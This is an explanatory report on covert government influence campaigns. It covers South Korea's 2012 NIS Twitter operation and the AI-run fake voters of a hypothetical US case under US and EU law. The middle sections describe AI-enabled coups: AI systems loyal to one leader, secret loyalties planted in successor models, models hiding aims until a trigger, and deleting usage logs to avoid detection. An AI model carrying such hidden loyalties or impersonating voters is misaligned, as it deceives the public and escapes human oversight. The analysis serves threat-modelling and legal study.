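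The agency said this work was a defence against North Korean propaganda. But Snopes' *South Korean Agency Confirms Efforts to Sway 2012 Election* (2017) reports that Won told a meeting eight months before the vote that "psychological operations against the South Korean public are pretty important, too."

The agents' work was much like any office job. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs their routine from court records. Agents received their tasks at daily meetings, then worked in internet cafés to hide the agency's connection to the posts. They had to report how many tweets they sent, how many followers they gained and how many posts by right-wing commentators they shared. They also handed over their passwords so the chief officer could check on them.

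The posts promoted Park Geun-hye, the ruling Saenuri Party's candidate, over Moon Jae-in of the main opposition party. *Distorting Democracy* (Doucette and Koo, 2013) quotes one that gave Park "a friendly smile" and Moon "startled rabbit eyes". Most were more serious, and some called Moon a traitor who would give up a sea border to North Korea.

The armed forces ran similar operations. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense admitted in its *2018 Defense White Paper* that two military commands posted false comments supporting the ruling party before the 2012 parliamentary and presidential elections. Prosecutors attributed more than 9,000 comments to one of them, the Cyber Command, according to Daum.

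### How many accounts and posts?

Published counts of the NIS posts range from a few thousand to 22 million. The citizen-media site Global Voices reported some of the first figures in July 2013, including some from an analysis by the Korean news organisation Newstapa. Doucette and Koo tracked the prosecutors' growing total. Yoo's *Former South Korean Spy Chief Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* gives the figure news agencies reported when an appeal court ruled in 2015.

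| Date of the figure | Source | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Global Voices | Online posts by nine agents | More than 5,000 |
| July 2013 | Newstapa, in Global Voices | All tweets from 658 accounts | 237,000, over a quarter of them political |
| Autumn 2013 | Prosecutors, in Doucette and Koo | Political tweets by agents | 1.2 million |
| December 2013 | Prosecutors, in Doucette and Koo | Political tweets by agents and contractors over two years | About 22 million |
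| February 2015 | Yoo | Messages on all platforms before the vote | 110,000 |
| 2019 | Keller and colleagues | Original tweets from June to December 2012 (an estimate) | More than 7 million |

Much of the difference comes from what each source counted. The 22 million tweets cover two years and include the contractors' work, while the first counts cover only the agents and accounts that investigators had found by then. The 2015 figure is probably low because it includes only what prosecutors could prove. Their evidence included 1,008 account names belonging to 716 separate accounts, but the judge refused to admit tweets from about 400 more that prosecutors strongly suspected.

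The estimate of 7 million is less certain than the court's evidence. Keller and colleagues had a 10% sample of Twitter, so they multiplied their count by ten. About 86% of the tweets they counted came from accounts that they suspected but no court had linked to the agency. The accounts in the court papers alone would give an estimate of about 1 million original tweets.

### What the accounts achieved

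Keller and colleagues had a list of fake accounts confirmed by evidence from outside the platform, which researchers on influence operations rarely get. The accounts posted mainly during office hours and less at weekends, when ordinary users posted most. Of roughly 100,000 original tweets in the sample, about 45,000 had the same text as tweets from other accounts, and more than half of those appeared in the same second as another copy. The researchers then searched for similar coordination and found 834 more suspect accounts. Fewer than 10% of these were still active years later, compared with 40% of ordinary accounts.

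The campaign was large, but few people seem to have paid attention to it. About 40% of the retweets that the known accounts received came from other accounts in the campaign. Ordinary users mentioned the known accounts less often than they mentioned one another. Known and suspected accounts together produced only a little over 1% of the original Korean-language tweets in the sample. Prosecutors put the agency's share of election-related tweets at about 30%, but that is a share of a much smaller total, and it doesn't show how many people read the tweets.

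Keller and colleagues blame the agency's incentives for part of this failure. Supervisors could easily count tweets but not easily tell whether they had persuaded anyone, so agents met their targets by copying and pasting. In an earlier paper, *How to Manipulate Social Media* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2017), they could match groups of accounts to particular agents by their habits.

This evidence covers only Twitter, where most Korean users leaned left, and it doesn't measure votes. Park won by 51.6% to 48%, so about 1.8% of voters would have had to switch to reverse the result. Snopes overstates the evidence when it begins its article by saying that the agency "successfully influenced" the election. The agency certainly tried, but nobody has shown that it changed the result.

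### Exposure before the vote

On December 11, 2012, eight days before the election, opposition politicians went to a studio flat in Seoul and found an NIS agent there. Asia Economy reports that they were acting on a tip that agency staff were posting illegal comments. The tipster knew where she worked, which suggests inside knowledge. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files, but she later gave investigators two computers. Emails on the computers listed Twitter accounts, passwords and the agents responsible for each account.

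The police soon undid most of the damage to the ruling party. Only hours after Moon accused the agent in a televised debate, they announced that they had found no wrongdoing, so voters heard about the campaign before the election but also heard the police deny it. Moon's side was then accused of trapping an innocent woman in her home. Prosecutors charged an opposition lawmaker with unlawfully confining her, but the courts acquitted him and ordered the state to compensate him.

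The police statement was wrong, since the agent had posted the comments. Kwon Eun-hee, a police officer who had led the investigation, said that superiors, including the Seoul police chief, had pressured her heavily. Prosecutors charged the chief with ordering a false announcement, but three courts acquitted him. The lower courts did not believe Kwon because other officers contradicted her (Kim, 2015, *Former Seoul police chief cleared of election law violation*). She then faced a possible investigation for perjury.

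A court convicted another senior Seoul officer of destroying key evidence, according to Herald Korea's *Appeals court upholds acquittal of ex Seoul police chief* (2014). That supports part of the whistleblower's account but doesn't show that the chief ordered a cover-up. By 2015 she had left the police and won a seat in parliament for the opposition, which her critics could use to question her motives. Her example would encourage few officers with families and mortgages, however well their country's laws protect whistleblowers.

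### Five years of trials

Prosecutors charged Won in June 2013, six months after the vote, when Park was already in office. The prosecutor general soon resigned after a newspaper accused him of fathering a child outside his marriage, amid allegations that the president's office and the NIS had been gathering information on him. The lead investigator was also removed from the case, officially for arresting NIS agents without first telling his superiors. Doucette and Koo also cite reports that the justice minister had pressed the prosecutor general to drop the election charges.

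In September 2014 a district court convicted Won of illegal involvement in politics but acquitted him of trying to influence the election, and gave him a suspended sentence of two and a half years. In February 2015 the Seoul High Court found that he had meant to interfere in the election and sentenced him to three years in prison, as DW's *South Korea jails former spy chief* (2015) reports. Five months later the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because it saw no explicit link between Won's orders and hundreds of the Twitter accounts.

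Parliament then impeached Park over a corruption scandal, the Constitutional Court upheld her removal in March 2017, and Moon won the election that followed in May. Within weeks he set up the task force that revealed the 30 outside teams. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that Park's party called the inquiry "politically motivated". Moon had an obvious interest in the result, but two courts had convicted Won while Park was still president.

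The High Court sentenced Won to four years in August 2017, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea's former spy chief jailed for election meddling* (2017). The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in April 2018. Eleven of its 13 justices agreed that he had broken both the election law and the law governing the agency. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lesson from the ruling* describes the agency's internal documents as the decisive evidence.

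The election result stood. Park served about four years and lost office over corruption, not the NIS posts. Her full five-year term would have ended about two months before the final judgment.

Other cases took even longer. *'Political Conspiracy' Former NIS Chief Won Sei-hoon Sentenced to 7 Years* (Cho) reports that Won received a further sentence in 2020 for offences that included running the civilian comment teams and misusing the agency's budget. In January 2026, more than 13 years after the election, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two of President Lee's former aides for using military personnel to manipulate opinion online (Financial News, *Supreme Court upholds conviction of Blue House staff*, 2026).

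An opposition party acted on a tip and exposed the campaign before the vote. Prosecutors and judges established much of the truth under the government that had benefited, though this took them between six months and just over two years. Parliament's response was weaker. In December 2013 the parties agreed that the NIS would answer to a parliamentary committee, but left its psychological warfare division in place. Won was first convicted while his party was still in power, but the full size of the civilian workforce came out only after the party had lost power.

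### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

The NIS needed thousands of people, and any of them could have refused or talked. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. They are writing about the seizure of power, using AI that is better than the best human experts at strategy, persuasion and hacking. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers and officials who may disobey, and they describe three ways AI could end that reliance.

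The first is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's examples, a popular president deploys AI systems throughout the executive branch and has them prioritize presidential orders, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media object, but the courts allow it. The systems then do the work of people who might have refused an illegal order.

AI could also have secret loyalties, serving one person while appearing to serve an institution. The head of an AI company might tell its current systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would then pass it on to the next generation. Researchers have built models that hide their aims until a chosen moment. But Forethought judged in 2025 that it would still be very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

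The last route is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI capabilities that rivals and overseers lack. A head of state could demand it on national security grounds. In a scenario from Forethought, a head of state takes control of all frontier AI development, and his party then wins landslides through "perfectly calibrated messaging and targeted influence campaigns". He later uses emergency powers against his opponents and dissolves the legislature.

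In the persuasion experiments, a conversation about a US presidential candidate gained about two percentage points, which doesn't suggest that a landslide is within reach. But a campaign no more persuasive than the Korean one would still be easier to hide if six people could run it.

Covert persuasion also requires less of AI than a coup does. The president's office needs a model that will carry out its instructions, but it doesn't need secret loyalties or exclusive access. The groups that ran AI campaigns from Iran, China and Israel in September 2026 used models that anyone can download. Exclusive access would help mainly by preventing the opposition from matching or detecting the campaign. A secret loyalty could help if it led a platform's detection system to overlook the president's accounts.

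### Which roles AI could fill

Most people in the Korean campaign wrote comments, and AI could replace nearly all of them. People ran the accounts in the eight campaigns that Stier, Keller and colleagues examined in *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*. IntelEye has since used AI agents instead. These agents can work at weekends and don't have to paste the same sentence into twenty accounts, though their coordination could still expose them.

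AI could also do much of the supervisors' work, by assigning subjects and reading every post instead of just counting them. But the AI agents might try to maximize replies, as the Koreans tried to maximize tweet totals. People would still have to choose the aim of the campaign and decide what to do if a journalist found it. At the NIS, only a few people had that authority. In 2020 a court sentenced Won, one of his deputies and the head of psychological operations.

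The agency hired contractors mainly for their labour, so an AI campaign would need far fewer. But it might need new kinds of contractors, such as the company that supplies the model or a seller of social media accounts like those IntelEye bought. Such a supplier could learn more about the whole operation than a Korean civilian paid to post comments.

A covert campaign also needs someone to pay for it. Replacing 3,500 commenters with AI would remove most of the payroll, along with the kind of payment records that Korean prosecutors used as evidence. The government would still have to pay for computing, though one that already buys AI for its ministries might be able to hide the cost in an existing contract. Even then, an official would have to approve the spending or agree not to ask about it.

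AI can replace a covert campaign's writers more easily than its technicians. Models can write much of the software, but a person has to give the system access to government computers and networks, which other people maintain. One of those administrators might notice the campaign without having agreed to take part.

AI does least to replace the people outside a campaign who could protect it. In South Korea, the police cleared the agent, and the investigation lost its two most important prosecutors. No court found that the NIS had arranged any of this, but it helped the agency more than posting more tweets would have. A president who wanted the same help would need a police chief and a minister willing to give it. Forethought argues that a leader might eventually automate such institutions too, including electoral commissions, but everyone would be able to see that happening.

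The six people in the president's office could therefore probably run the 5,000 accounts themselves, but keeping anyone else from finding out would be harder.

### Would a smaller team keep the secret?

Suppose each participant has a 0.1% chance of exposing the campaign, independently of the others. A campaign with 3,570 participants, roughly the Korean number, would stay secret about 3% of the time (0.999^3570), while one with six would stay secret more than 99% of the time.

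This exaggerates the advantage of a small team because it treats every participant alike. A civilian paid to write comments may not have known who was behind the work, and so could have told a reporter very little. Each of the president's six aides could describe the whole operation and say who ordered it. If each had a 5% chance of talking, the chance of exposure would be about 26%. The investigation in Seoul began with a single tip about one flat.

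Computer records can also expose a campaign. The emails on the agent's computers linked people to accounts, and an AI system could keep a fuller record of its instructions and everything it posted. Forethought recommends that AI companies log how people use their models and review the logs for patterns, since a single request can look harmless. Thousands of replies from different invented people, all written for one customer, would look suspicious even if each one looked as harmless as the invented nurse's reply about hospital beds.

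The value of such a log depends on who holds it. The president doesn't directly control an AI company's records. But if officials run the model on government computers, they control the records and can delete them or never keep any. The Korean agent deleted files with the police outside her door, and the president's aides would have much more time to delete theirs.

Buying AI leaves records such as contracts and invoices, and Forethought notes that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But it is hard to tell from an invoice how a general AI service was used, and officials may not need a contract to use a freely downloadable model. The model might also refuse to impersonate voters, but that depends on how its developer trained it and whether officials can get a version without that restriction.

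A campaign with fewer people would therefore depend more on its records staying hidden. If the president's party lost the next election, the new government might find the logs, as Moon's task force found the civilian teams. If the party won and deleted the logs, the best remaining evidence would be the aides' testimony, and any aide who came forward would be admitting their own part in the campaign.

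## What United States law forbids

Suppose the president's six aides want to avoid signing their own contract with an AI company. The Labor Department already pays one for a service that answers questions about benefits, and an aide persuades a department official to share access. The aides then use the department's account to run all 5,000 invented voters, including the nurse and the welder.

Covert government use of AI to sway elections is illegal, mainly because it uses public money. Congress bars agencies from spending public funds on domestic propaganda, and other laws punish officials who use their positions to affect an election. But no federal statute explicitly makes it a crime for the government to pose as its own citizens to win their votes. A prosecutor would have to rely on laws written for other purposes, and some of the best-known ones don't apply.

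| Law | Whom it binds | Heaviest penalty | Does it cover the aides' campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda rider | Anyone spending money that Congress has appropriated | None of its own | Yes, if public money pays for any of it |
| Antideficiency Act | Federal officers and employees | Two years in prison | Yes, because the rider bars the spending |
| Covert-action statute (50 U.S.C. 3093) | The president and federal agencies | None of its own | Probably not, if the campaign is purely domestic |
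| Smith–Mundt Act | The State Department and the government's foreign broadcasters | None of its own | No |
| Hatch Act | Federal employees, but not the president or vice president | Dismissal and a five-year ban on federal jobs | Yes, for the aides |
| Section 595 of the criminal code | Officials in administrative posts | One year in prison | Probably |
| Campaign-finance law | Candidates, parties, companies and individuals | Five years in prison | Not the department's own spending |
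| First Amendment | The government | Court orders | Probably not |

### The ban on propaganda spending

Congress has put a clause against propaganda in its spending laws since 1951. The fiscal 2026 version of this propaganda rider, Section 718, bars the use of appropriated money "for publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless Congress has authorised it. The ban extends to indirect spending and to private contractors, so the Labor Department can't avoid it by having an AI company write propaganda posts. It also covers money from "any other Act". Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* says this arguably includes the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large tax and spending law of 2025.

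Congress has to keep renewing the rider. The fiscal 2026 version became law on February 3, 2026, according to Legilist's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), but that fiscal year ended on September 30. The government now runs on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. An earlier stopgap continued spending under the "authority and conditions" of the previous year's laws, which kept riders in force. If the current stopgap uses the same wording, the ban still applies.

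Congress never defined "propaganda", so the meaning has come largely from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In decades of decisions, GAO has found three kinds of material illegal:

- self-aggrandizement, in which an agency glorifies itself or its officials
- purely partisan material, designed to help a party or candidate
- covert propaganda, in which an agency hides that it is the source

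The nurse's posts are both partisan and covert. GAO has classified much milder conduct as partisan, including an Education Department contract for a media analysis that looked at whether the Republican Party was committed to education.

GAO otherwise reads the ban narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's 2005 report to Congress, *Public Relations and Propaganda*, notes that GAO has seldom found violations and that agencies may hire public relations firms. The Labor Department could probably praise the president's policies in its own name without breaking the law.

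Two related laws would matter if the nurse urged her neighbours to write to their representatives about a hospital bill. Section 715 of the same spending law bars agencies from using public money to stir up pressure on Congress over pending legislation, and a 1919 statute has a similar aim. As of 2012, the Justice Department had never prosecuted anyone under the 1919 statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Agency Public Communications* (2012). Neither law covers posts that only ask people to vote for somebody.

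### The Thunderclap decision

GAO has applied the rider to a message that the government wrote and posted through other people's accounts. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used Thunderclap to seek support for a proposed rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects. Thunderclap was a service that sent one message at the same moment from the accounts of everyone who had signed up. On September 29, it posted EPA's message on 980 accounts. The message began "Clean water is important to me" and went on to support EPA's efforts. Thunderclap estimated that the message could have reached about 1.8 million people.

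GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2015) found that EPA's message was covert propaganda because the 1.8 million friends and followers who were its intended audience could not tell that EPA had written it. The 980 supporters who shared the message knew, because the sign-up page carried the agency's name, but GAO's test is whether the intended audience can identify the source. GAO had ruled the same way on government-made news videos when television stations knew the source but viewers didn't. It did not object to tweets that EPA wrote for supporters in another part of the campaign, which ended with the agency's Twitter handle.

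EPA rejected the decision. In a letter to GAO's head, EPA (2016) argued that its supporters had chosen to take part and could rewrite everything except the link, that it hadn't paid them, and that it couldn't control what they posted. It also pointed out that in 2009 GAO had cleared the Defense Department, which had given talking points to retired officers who appeared as media analysts. GAO thought that case was different because the department had not engaged the officers to deliver a particular message. EPA disciplined nobody and said it had no further steps to take.

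EPA's argument was reasonable, since someone who reads a message, has the chance to change it and posts it under their own name has arguably made it their own. The president's aides couldn't use this defence, because the nurse isn't a real person and the aides' AI system writes all her posts. The dispute between GAO and EPA would matter if the aides instead recruited real supporters to post messages written by the AI. GAO would probably treat that as it treated Thunderclap, and the Labor Department could respond as EPA did.

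### Where GAO and the Justice Department disagree

The executive branch doesn't accept GAO's legal conclusions as final. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives the executive branch its official interpretations of the law. Its March 2005 memo to agencies about GAO's reading of the rider, *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases*, said that GAO is part of the legislative branch and can't bind them.

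GAO and the Office of Legal Counsel disagreed about video news releases, which agencies made in the style of television reports and which local stations broadcast as news. GAO considered some of these illegal because viewers couldn't tell that the government had made them. The Office of Legal Counsel thought the videos were legal, even if they hid their source, as long as they gave information about a government programme without arguing for a point of view.

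The two offices agree that the ban covers hidden advocacy. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1988 that it applies to "covert attempts to mold opinion through the undisclosed use of third parties." The invented welder, who tells other opposition supporters that he may stay at home, is plainly meant to mold opinion, so his posts would be illegal under either office's reading.

The difference could matter for accounts that only post accurate hospital waiting times, without comment. GAO would still object to the hidden source. A government lawyer could claim that the posts were informative, but that would be hard to believe if they appeared only in twenty marginal districts and only when the figures hurt the opposition.

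A separate provision in the House version of the fiscal 2026 spending bill would bar agencies from producing a "prepackaged news story," including a video, unless its text or audio discloses who made it. This rule wouldn't obviously cover a nurse's comment in a local Facebook group, because that isn't a news story.

### From an illegal purpose to a crime

The rider carries no penalty of its own, but breaking it can violate the Antideficiency Act, an 1870 law that forbids federal employees to spend money Congress has not provided. GAO reasons that when Congress bars spending on a purpose, the amount available for it is zero, so any spending exceeds that amount. An employee who knowingly and wilfully violates the act faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Agencies can also suspend or dismiss employees for violations, which they must report to the president, Congress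 and GAO.

The low cost of running the accounts would not excuse the spending. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) concerns the Disinformation Governance Board, which the department created in 2022 although Congress had barred it from spending money to reorganise itself. The department dissolved the board within months, before it met. GAO still found that the department broke the law when its secretary signed the board's charter, and made no exception for small sums. But GAO issued the decision in May 2026, four years after a senator asked for it, and a similar delay would outlast the term that the president's aides were trying to win.

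The aides might argue that their campaign cost nothing extra, because the Labor Department already paid a flat fee for its AI service. This probably wouldn't persuade GAO, which told EPA to work out the cost of Thunderclap even though the agency had not tracked the staff time. The aides would have a better argument that they didn't make the decision, since the Act punishes an employee who makes or authorises the spending, which best describes the Labor Department official. Prosecutors could still charge the aides with helping or conspiring with that official.

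Such charges would be unprecedented. Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025) reports that nobody has ever received a criminal penalty under the Antideficiency Act. Lesser punishments are also rare. American Action Forum's *Antideficiency Act primer* counts eight federal employees suspended or removed since 2005, although agencies sent GAO nine reports of violations in fiscal 2025 alone. Most violations are accidental, so the lack of prosecutions is partly because prosecutors have had few cases as serious as this one.

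The threat of prison still makes officials careful. American Action Forum quotes an IRS employee who testified that staff take the Act "very seriously" for this reason. The Labor Department official might therefore refuse the aide's request or ask for it in writing. But the threat works only if officials believe somebody might prosecute. In Axios' *Trump shutdown workarounds test a 150-year-old law* (2025), Georgetown law professor David Super says the criminal penalties were once a strength but are now a weakness, because the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges.

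A later government could also prosecute, because the statute of limitations is five years. Roll Call notes that GAO found violations during the 2018–19 government shutdown, under President Trump, and that the Biden administration had time to bring charges but did not. Super considers those violations much less serious than more recent ones, so a later government might not follow that precedent for a secret re-election campaign.

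A 2005 Senate bill, which Congress didn't pass, would have written the rider's categories into permanent law, fined officials who authorised propaganda, and let private citizens sue them.

### The covert-action statute

50 U.S.C. 3093, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, seems to fit the aides' campaign best. It prohibits any covert action by the United States "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media," wording that, read alone, describes the nurse exactly.

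But the same statute defines covert action as an attempt "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the government means to hide its role. The ban therefore applies only to an operation that meets this definition and is also meant to influence Americans. Small changes to the campaign would change the result:

- If the aides run fake voters in twenty American districts to win those seats, they are not trying to change conditions abroad. The operation isn't a covert action, so the ban doesn't apply.
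- If they run fake accounts in another country to discredit its government, and intend the stories to reach American voters, the operation is a covert action and the ban applies.
- If they run the same foreign accounts, and American newspapers pick up the stories without the aides intending it, the ban doesn't apply.

It would be odd for Congress to forbid the government from influencing American voters through a foreign operation but let it target them directly. A court might try to avoid that result by reading the ban more broadly, but the definition is explicit and applies to the whole subchapter. More likely, Congress was regulating foreign operations and didn't expect to need a rule in this law for purely domestic ones.

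The campaign can fall outside the ban and still be illegal. The president can authorise a covert action only with a finding, a formal decision that the operation supports foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding can't authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a statute, so the president couldn't use one to override the propaganda rider.

The definition of covert action also weakens oversight. Agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed about covert actions, but they could argue that a domestic campaign isn't one. The law separately requires the president to report illegal intelligence activities. That duty would be hard to avoid if the CIA ran the accounts, but it applies less clearly if they are run under a Labor Department contract for answering questions about benefits.

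Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, repeats the statute's ban with nearly the same definition, so it leaves the same gap. It adds a useful rule on undisclosed participation, which limits how people working for intelligence agencies may join organisations in the United States without revealing who they work for. With narrow exceptions, they may not do so to influence the organisation or its members. An intelligence officer who joined a parents' association under a false name to change its members' politics would break this rule. It is less clear whether an open discussion of the local hospital counts as an organisation, and the rule doesn't bind the Labor Department or White House staff who are not working for an intelligence agency. A president can also amend the order.

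The military has stricter limits. 10 U.S.C. 2241a bans domestic propaganda by the Defense Department, and the ban doesn't need yearly renewal. A Pentagon lawyer reached the same result on different grounds in a 2006 memo, quoted by mountainrunner (2023) in *No, the Smith-Mundt Act does not apply to the Defense Department*. Agencies may do only what Congress has authorised and funded, and Congress had paid for military influence operations abroad but never at home, so the lawyer concluded that the department "lacks the authority to engage in domestic influence operations." That reasoning would also apply to the Labor Department, which Congress has never funded to pose as voters.

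The purpose statute of 1809 makes this principle general by requiring agencies to spend money only on what Congress provided it for. Money provided for answering questions about benefits clearly can't be spent on arguing about hospitals under a false name. But Roll Call describes the statute as fairly toothless, so the Antideficiency Act's penalties matter.

### A common mistake about the Smith–Mundt Act

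The Smith–Mundt Act restricted only material made for audiences abroad. It never banned all government propaganda inside the United States, though many people believe that it did and that Congress lifted the ban in 2012.

The amendment, which took effect in 2013, relaxed that restriction. It was also meant to end the confusion by stating that this part of the Act applies only to the State Department and the broadcasting board. As mountainrunner explains, the amendment's sponsor wanted to stop military lawyers from treating the Act as a limit on the Defense Department. Even the 2006 memo had cited the Act as a sign of what Congress wanted.

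The Act doesn't affect the aides' campaign because it has never bound the Labor Department, before or after the amendment. The amendment doesn't allow even the State Department and the broadcasters to run fake voters, because the law still forbids them to use money for their foreign information programmes to influence public opinion in the United States.

### Officials who interfere in elections

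The Hatch Act bars federal employees from using their official authority to affect the result of an election, and bars most of them from campaigning while on duty. The aides and the Labor Department official would all be violating the Act. Some senior White House staff may do political work during office hours, but only if the Treasury doesn't pay the costs, and in this case the Treasury pays for the AI.

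The Hatch Act exempts the president and vice president. The president could therefore order a covert influence campaign without breaking the law, although the aides who carried it out would be violating it. The usual punishments are employment penalties, such as dismissal, and the statute caps fines at $1,000. These penalties may do little to deter an aide who expects the president to stay in power.

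During the government shutdown of October 2025, the housing department's website carried a banner claiming that "The Radical Left in Congress shut down the government", as Bond, McLaughlin and Fowler (2025) report in *Trump administration uses taxpayer dollars to blame Democrats for government shutdown*. The watchdog group Public Citizen filed a Hatch Act complaint. But none of the agencies' messages directly mentioned an election, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats*, which makes it harder to show that they were campaigning. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, lawmakers also asked GAO to investigate possible violations of the propaganda rider.

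If someone had the evidence, the fake voters would be an easier case than the banners. The nurse attacks a named candidate's hospital plan just before an election, and the aides chose her district because the race there was close. The banners, however, were on an official website, where anyone could see them and complain.

Criminal law covers some of the same conduct. Section 595 of the federal criminal code punishes officials in administrative posts who use their authority to affect a federal election in connection with federally financed activity. It would probably cover the Labor Department official, and perhaps the aides. Section 610 forbids anyone, including the president, to command or coerce a federal employee to engage in political activity, and violations are punishable by up to three years in prison. It would apply if an aide ordered the official to cooperate, but not if the official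 helped willingly.

Prosecutors might also use the law against conspiring to defraud the United States, which carries up to five years in prison. "Defraud" here includes obstructing the lawful work of government by deceit. In the Watergate case of 1974, prosecutors used this law against former aides to President Nixon, on the theory that the aides had corrupted the honest work of the CIA, the FBI and the Justice Department. In 2018 the Justice Department charged a Russian company and its staff with the same offence for posing as Americans online. But that case relied on rules for foreigners, who must register some political work and may not spend money on US elections. Prosecutors pursuing the president's aides would do better to follow the Watergate theory and focus on the misuse of the Labor Department.

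Laws against suppressing votes are a poor fit for the welder's case. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey, who had spread posts telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. Even with proof of a conspiracy, the welder's case would differ from Mackey's because the welder says only that he may not bother to vote, which misleads people about him but not about how to vote.

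### Why campaign-finance law misses government spending

Campaign-finance law requires campaigns to disclose their donors and spending, and limits how much donors can give. But it regulates contributions and expenditures by a "person", and its definition of that word excludes the federal government. If the Labor Department secretly paid for fake voters to help the president's party win twenty seats, the payment would therefore not be a campaign contribution under the ordinary definition, even though it would be worth a great deal to the party.

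This exclusion is usually sensible, because a department shouldn't have to register as a political committee every time it announces a popular policy. But it means that preventing agencies from campaigning depends on other laws, namely the propaganda rider and the Hatch Act.

The legal result changes if someone other than the government pays for the AI service. An AI company that knowingly gave the aides free service to help the party's candidates could be making an illegal contribution, since companies may not contribute to candidates and a separate ban covers federal contractors. If the party paid the company, it would have to report the spending, but it might describe the payment only as "digital services". The propaganda rider wouldn't apply unless the campaign also used public money, for example by having the aides work on it during their paid hours.

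Even a party that reported the payment might not have to put its name on the nurse's posts. Federal rules require disclaimers on many political advertisements, but generally exempt internet posts that nobody has paid a website to carry or promote. The exemption was meant to let ordinary people praise a candidate on Facebook without adding a legal notice. It also covers a network of AI-run accounts, because the network posts in the same places and in the same way.

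A separate provision forbids candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent's campaign in a damaging way. It would cover a fake statement from the opposition candidate's office, but the welder claims only to be a past supporter of the candidate.

### Does the First Amendment protect voters from their government?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to censor people or make them speak. It doesn't generally stop the government from expressing its own views, and courts let it choose which policies to promote. Voters who learned the truth about the nurse couldn't easily claim that she had violated their freedom of speech, because they could still say whatever they liked.

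In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), some cattle sellers objected to having to pay for a government programme that advertised beef, because they disagreed with its message. Many of the advertisements named "America's Beef Producers" as the funder. The Supreme Court ruled against the sellers because the government controlled the message, and whether viewers realised this didn't matter for the sellers' claim. Justice David Souter dissented, arguing that the government can't rely on its accountability to voters when it hides that it is speaking.

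The ruling doesn't give the government a right to deceive voters. It concerned people who had to fund advertisements for beef, not voters who saw advertisements for a candidate. But it makes a constitutional challenge to the nurse harder, because the Court did not make disclosure a condition of government speech. Voters might argue instead that secret campaigning by the state undermines their right to vote, but no established rule gives them a clear way to win.

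The case would be stronger if the aides used real people's names. In 2025 a federal judge found that the Education Department had violated its employees' rights by putting partisan text in their automatic email replies. An account that impersonated a real nurse would also attribute statements to someone who hadn't made them. This argument wouldn't apply to an invented nurse, who has no rights.

Congress would also face fewer First Amendment obstacles in closing these gaps than in regulating private bots. Courts would probably strike down much of a law against anonymous political accounts, because it would restrict ordinary citizens, who have a right to speak anonymously. A law that only required federal agencies to identify themselves would avoid this problem, since the government can't claim that right.

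### How the European Union's rules differ

Most of the American rules depend on who paid for or ran the campaign. The European Union also regulates the methods. Its AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this leads them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers public authorities as well as companies.

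The fake voters would clearly count as a deceptive technique. A changed vote is less clearly a "significant harm", since the voter loses no money and suffers no injury. A regulator could point to harm to the election as a whole, but the effect on each person might be very small. Nobody has yet tested this question in a case about a government.

The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, fit the campaign better. Political advertisements must carry a label naming their sponsor, and material that a political organisation produces itself can count as advertising. The rules exempt official government information unless it is designed to influence an election. A ministry that ran the invented nurse's account would have to label her posts, which would reveal the government role that the account was meant to hide.

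The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A secret re-election campaign doesn't serve any of these purposes, but a government could describe it as a defence against foreign propaganda, as South Korea's spy agency did. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a country can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A regulator would still need enough evidence to challenge the government's description, and the government could classify most of that evidence.

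The penalties are also weaker for governments than for companies. A company that breaks the AI Act's ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member country decides whether to fine its own public authorities.

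## Who could enforce the law against a sitting government

American law has a similar weakness, because the president appoints most of the officials who would enforce it against the president's own aides. To judge whether anyone could stop the aides' campaign, it helps to ask whether they would learn of it, whether they are independent of the people running it, whether they can act before the vote, and what remedy they can impose.

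The table applies these questions to the fake voters that the aides run through the Labor Department's AI account. It assumes that the president's party still controls Congress.

| Check | Would it learn of the campaign? | Is it independent of the president? | Could it act before the vote? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | From an insider or a subpoena | The opposition is, but the majority may not be | Hearings yes, impeachment probably not | Question officials, cut funding, impeach |
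| GAO | From a tip, if the department cooperates | Yes | Unlikely | Publish a legal finding |
| Inspector general | Perhaps, through an audit or a tip | No | Perhaps | Report to Congress, refer a case to prosecutors |
| Office of Special Counsel | From a complaint | No | Perhaps | Seek discipline for employees |
| Justice Department | Perhaps, through its own investigators | No | Unlikely | Prosecute the aides |
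| Federal courts | Only if somebody brings a case | Yes | Yes, with good evidence | Order the campaign to stop |
| State officials and prosecutors | From a tip or a platform | Yes | Perhaps | Investigate, prosecute, sometimes order a new election |
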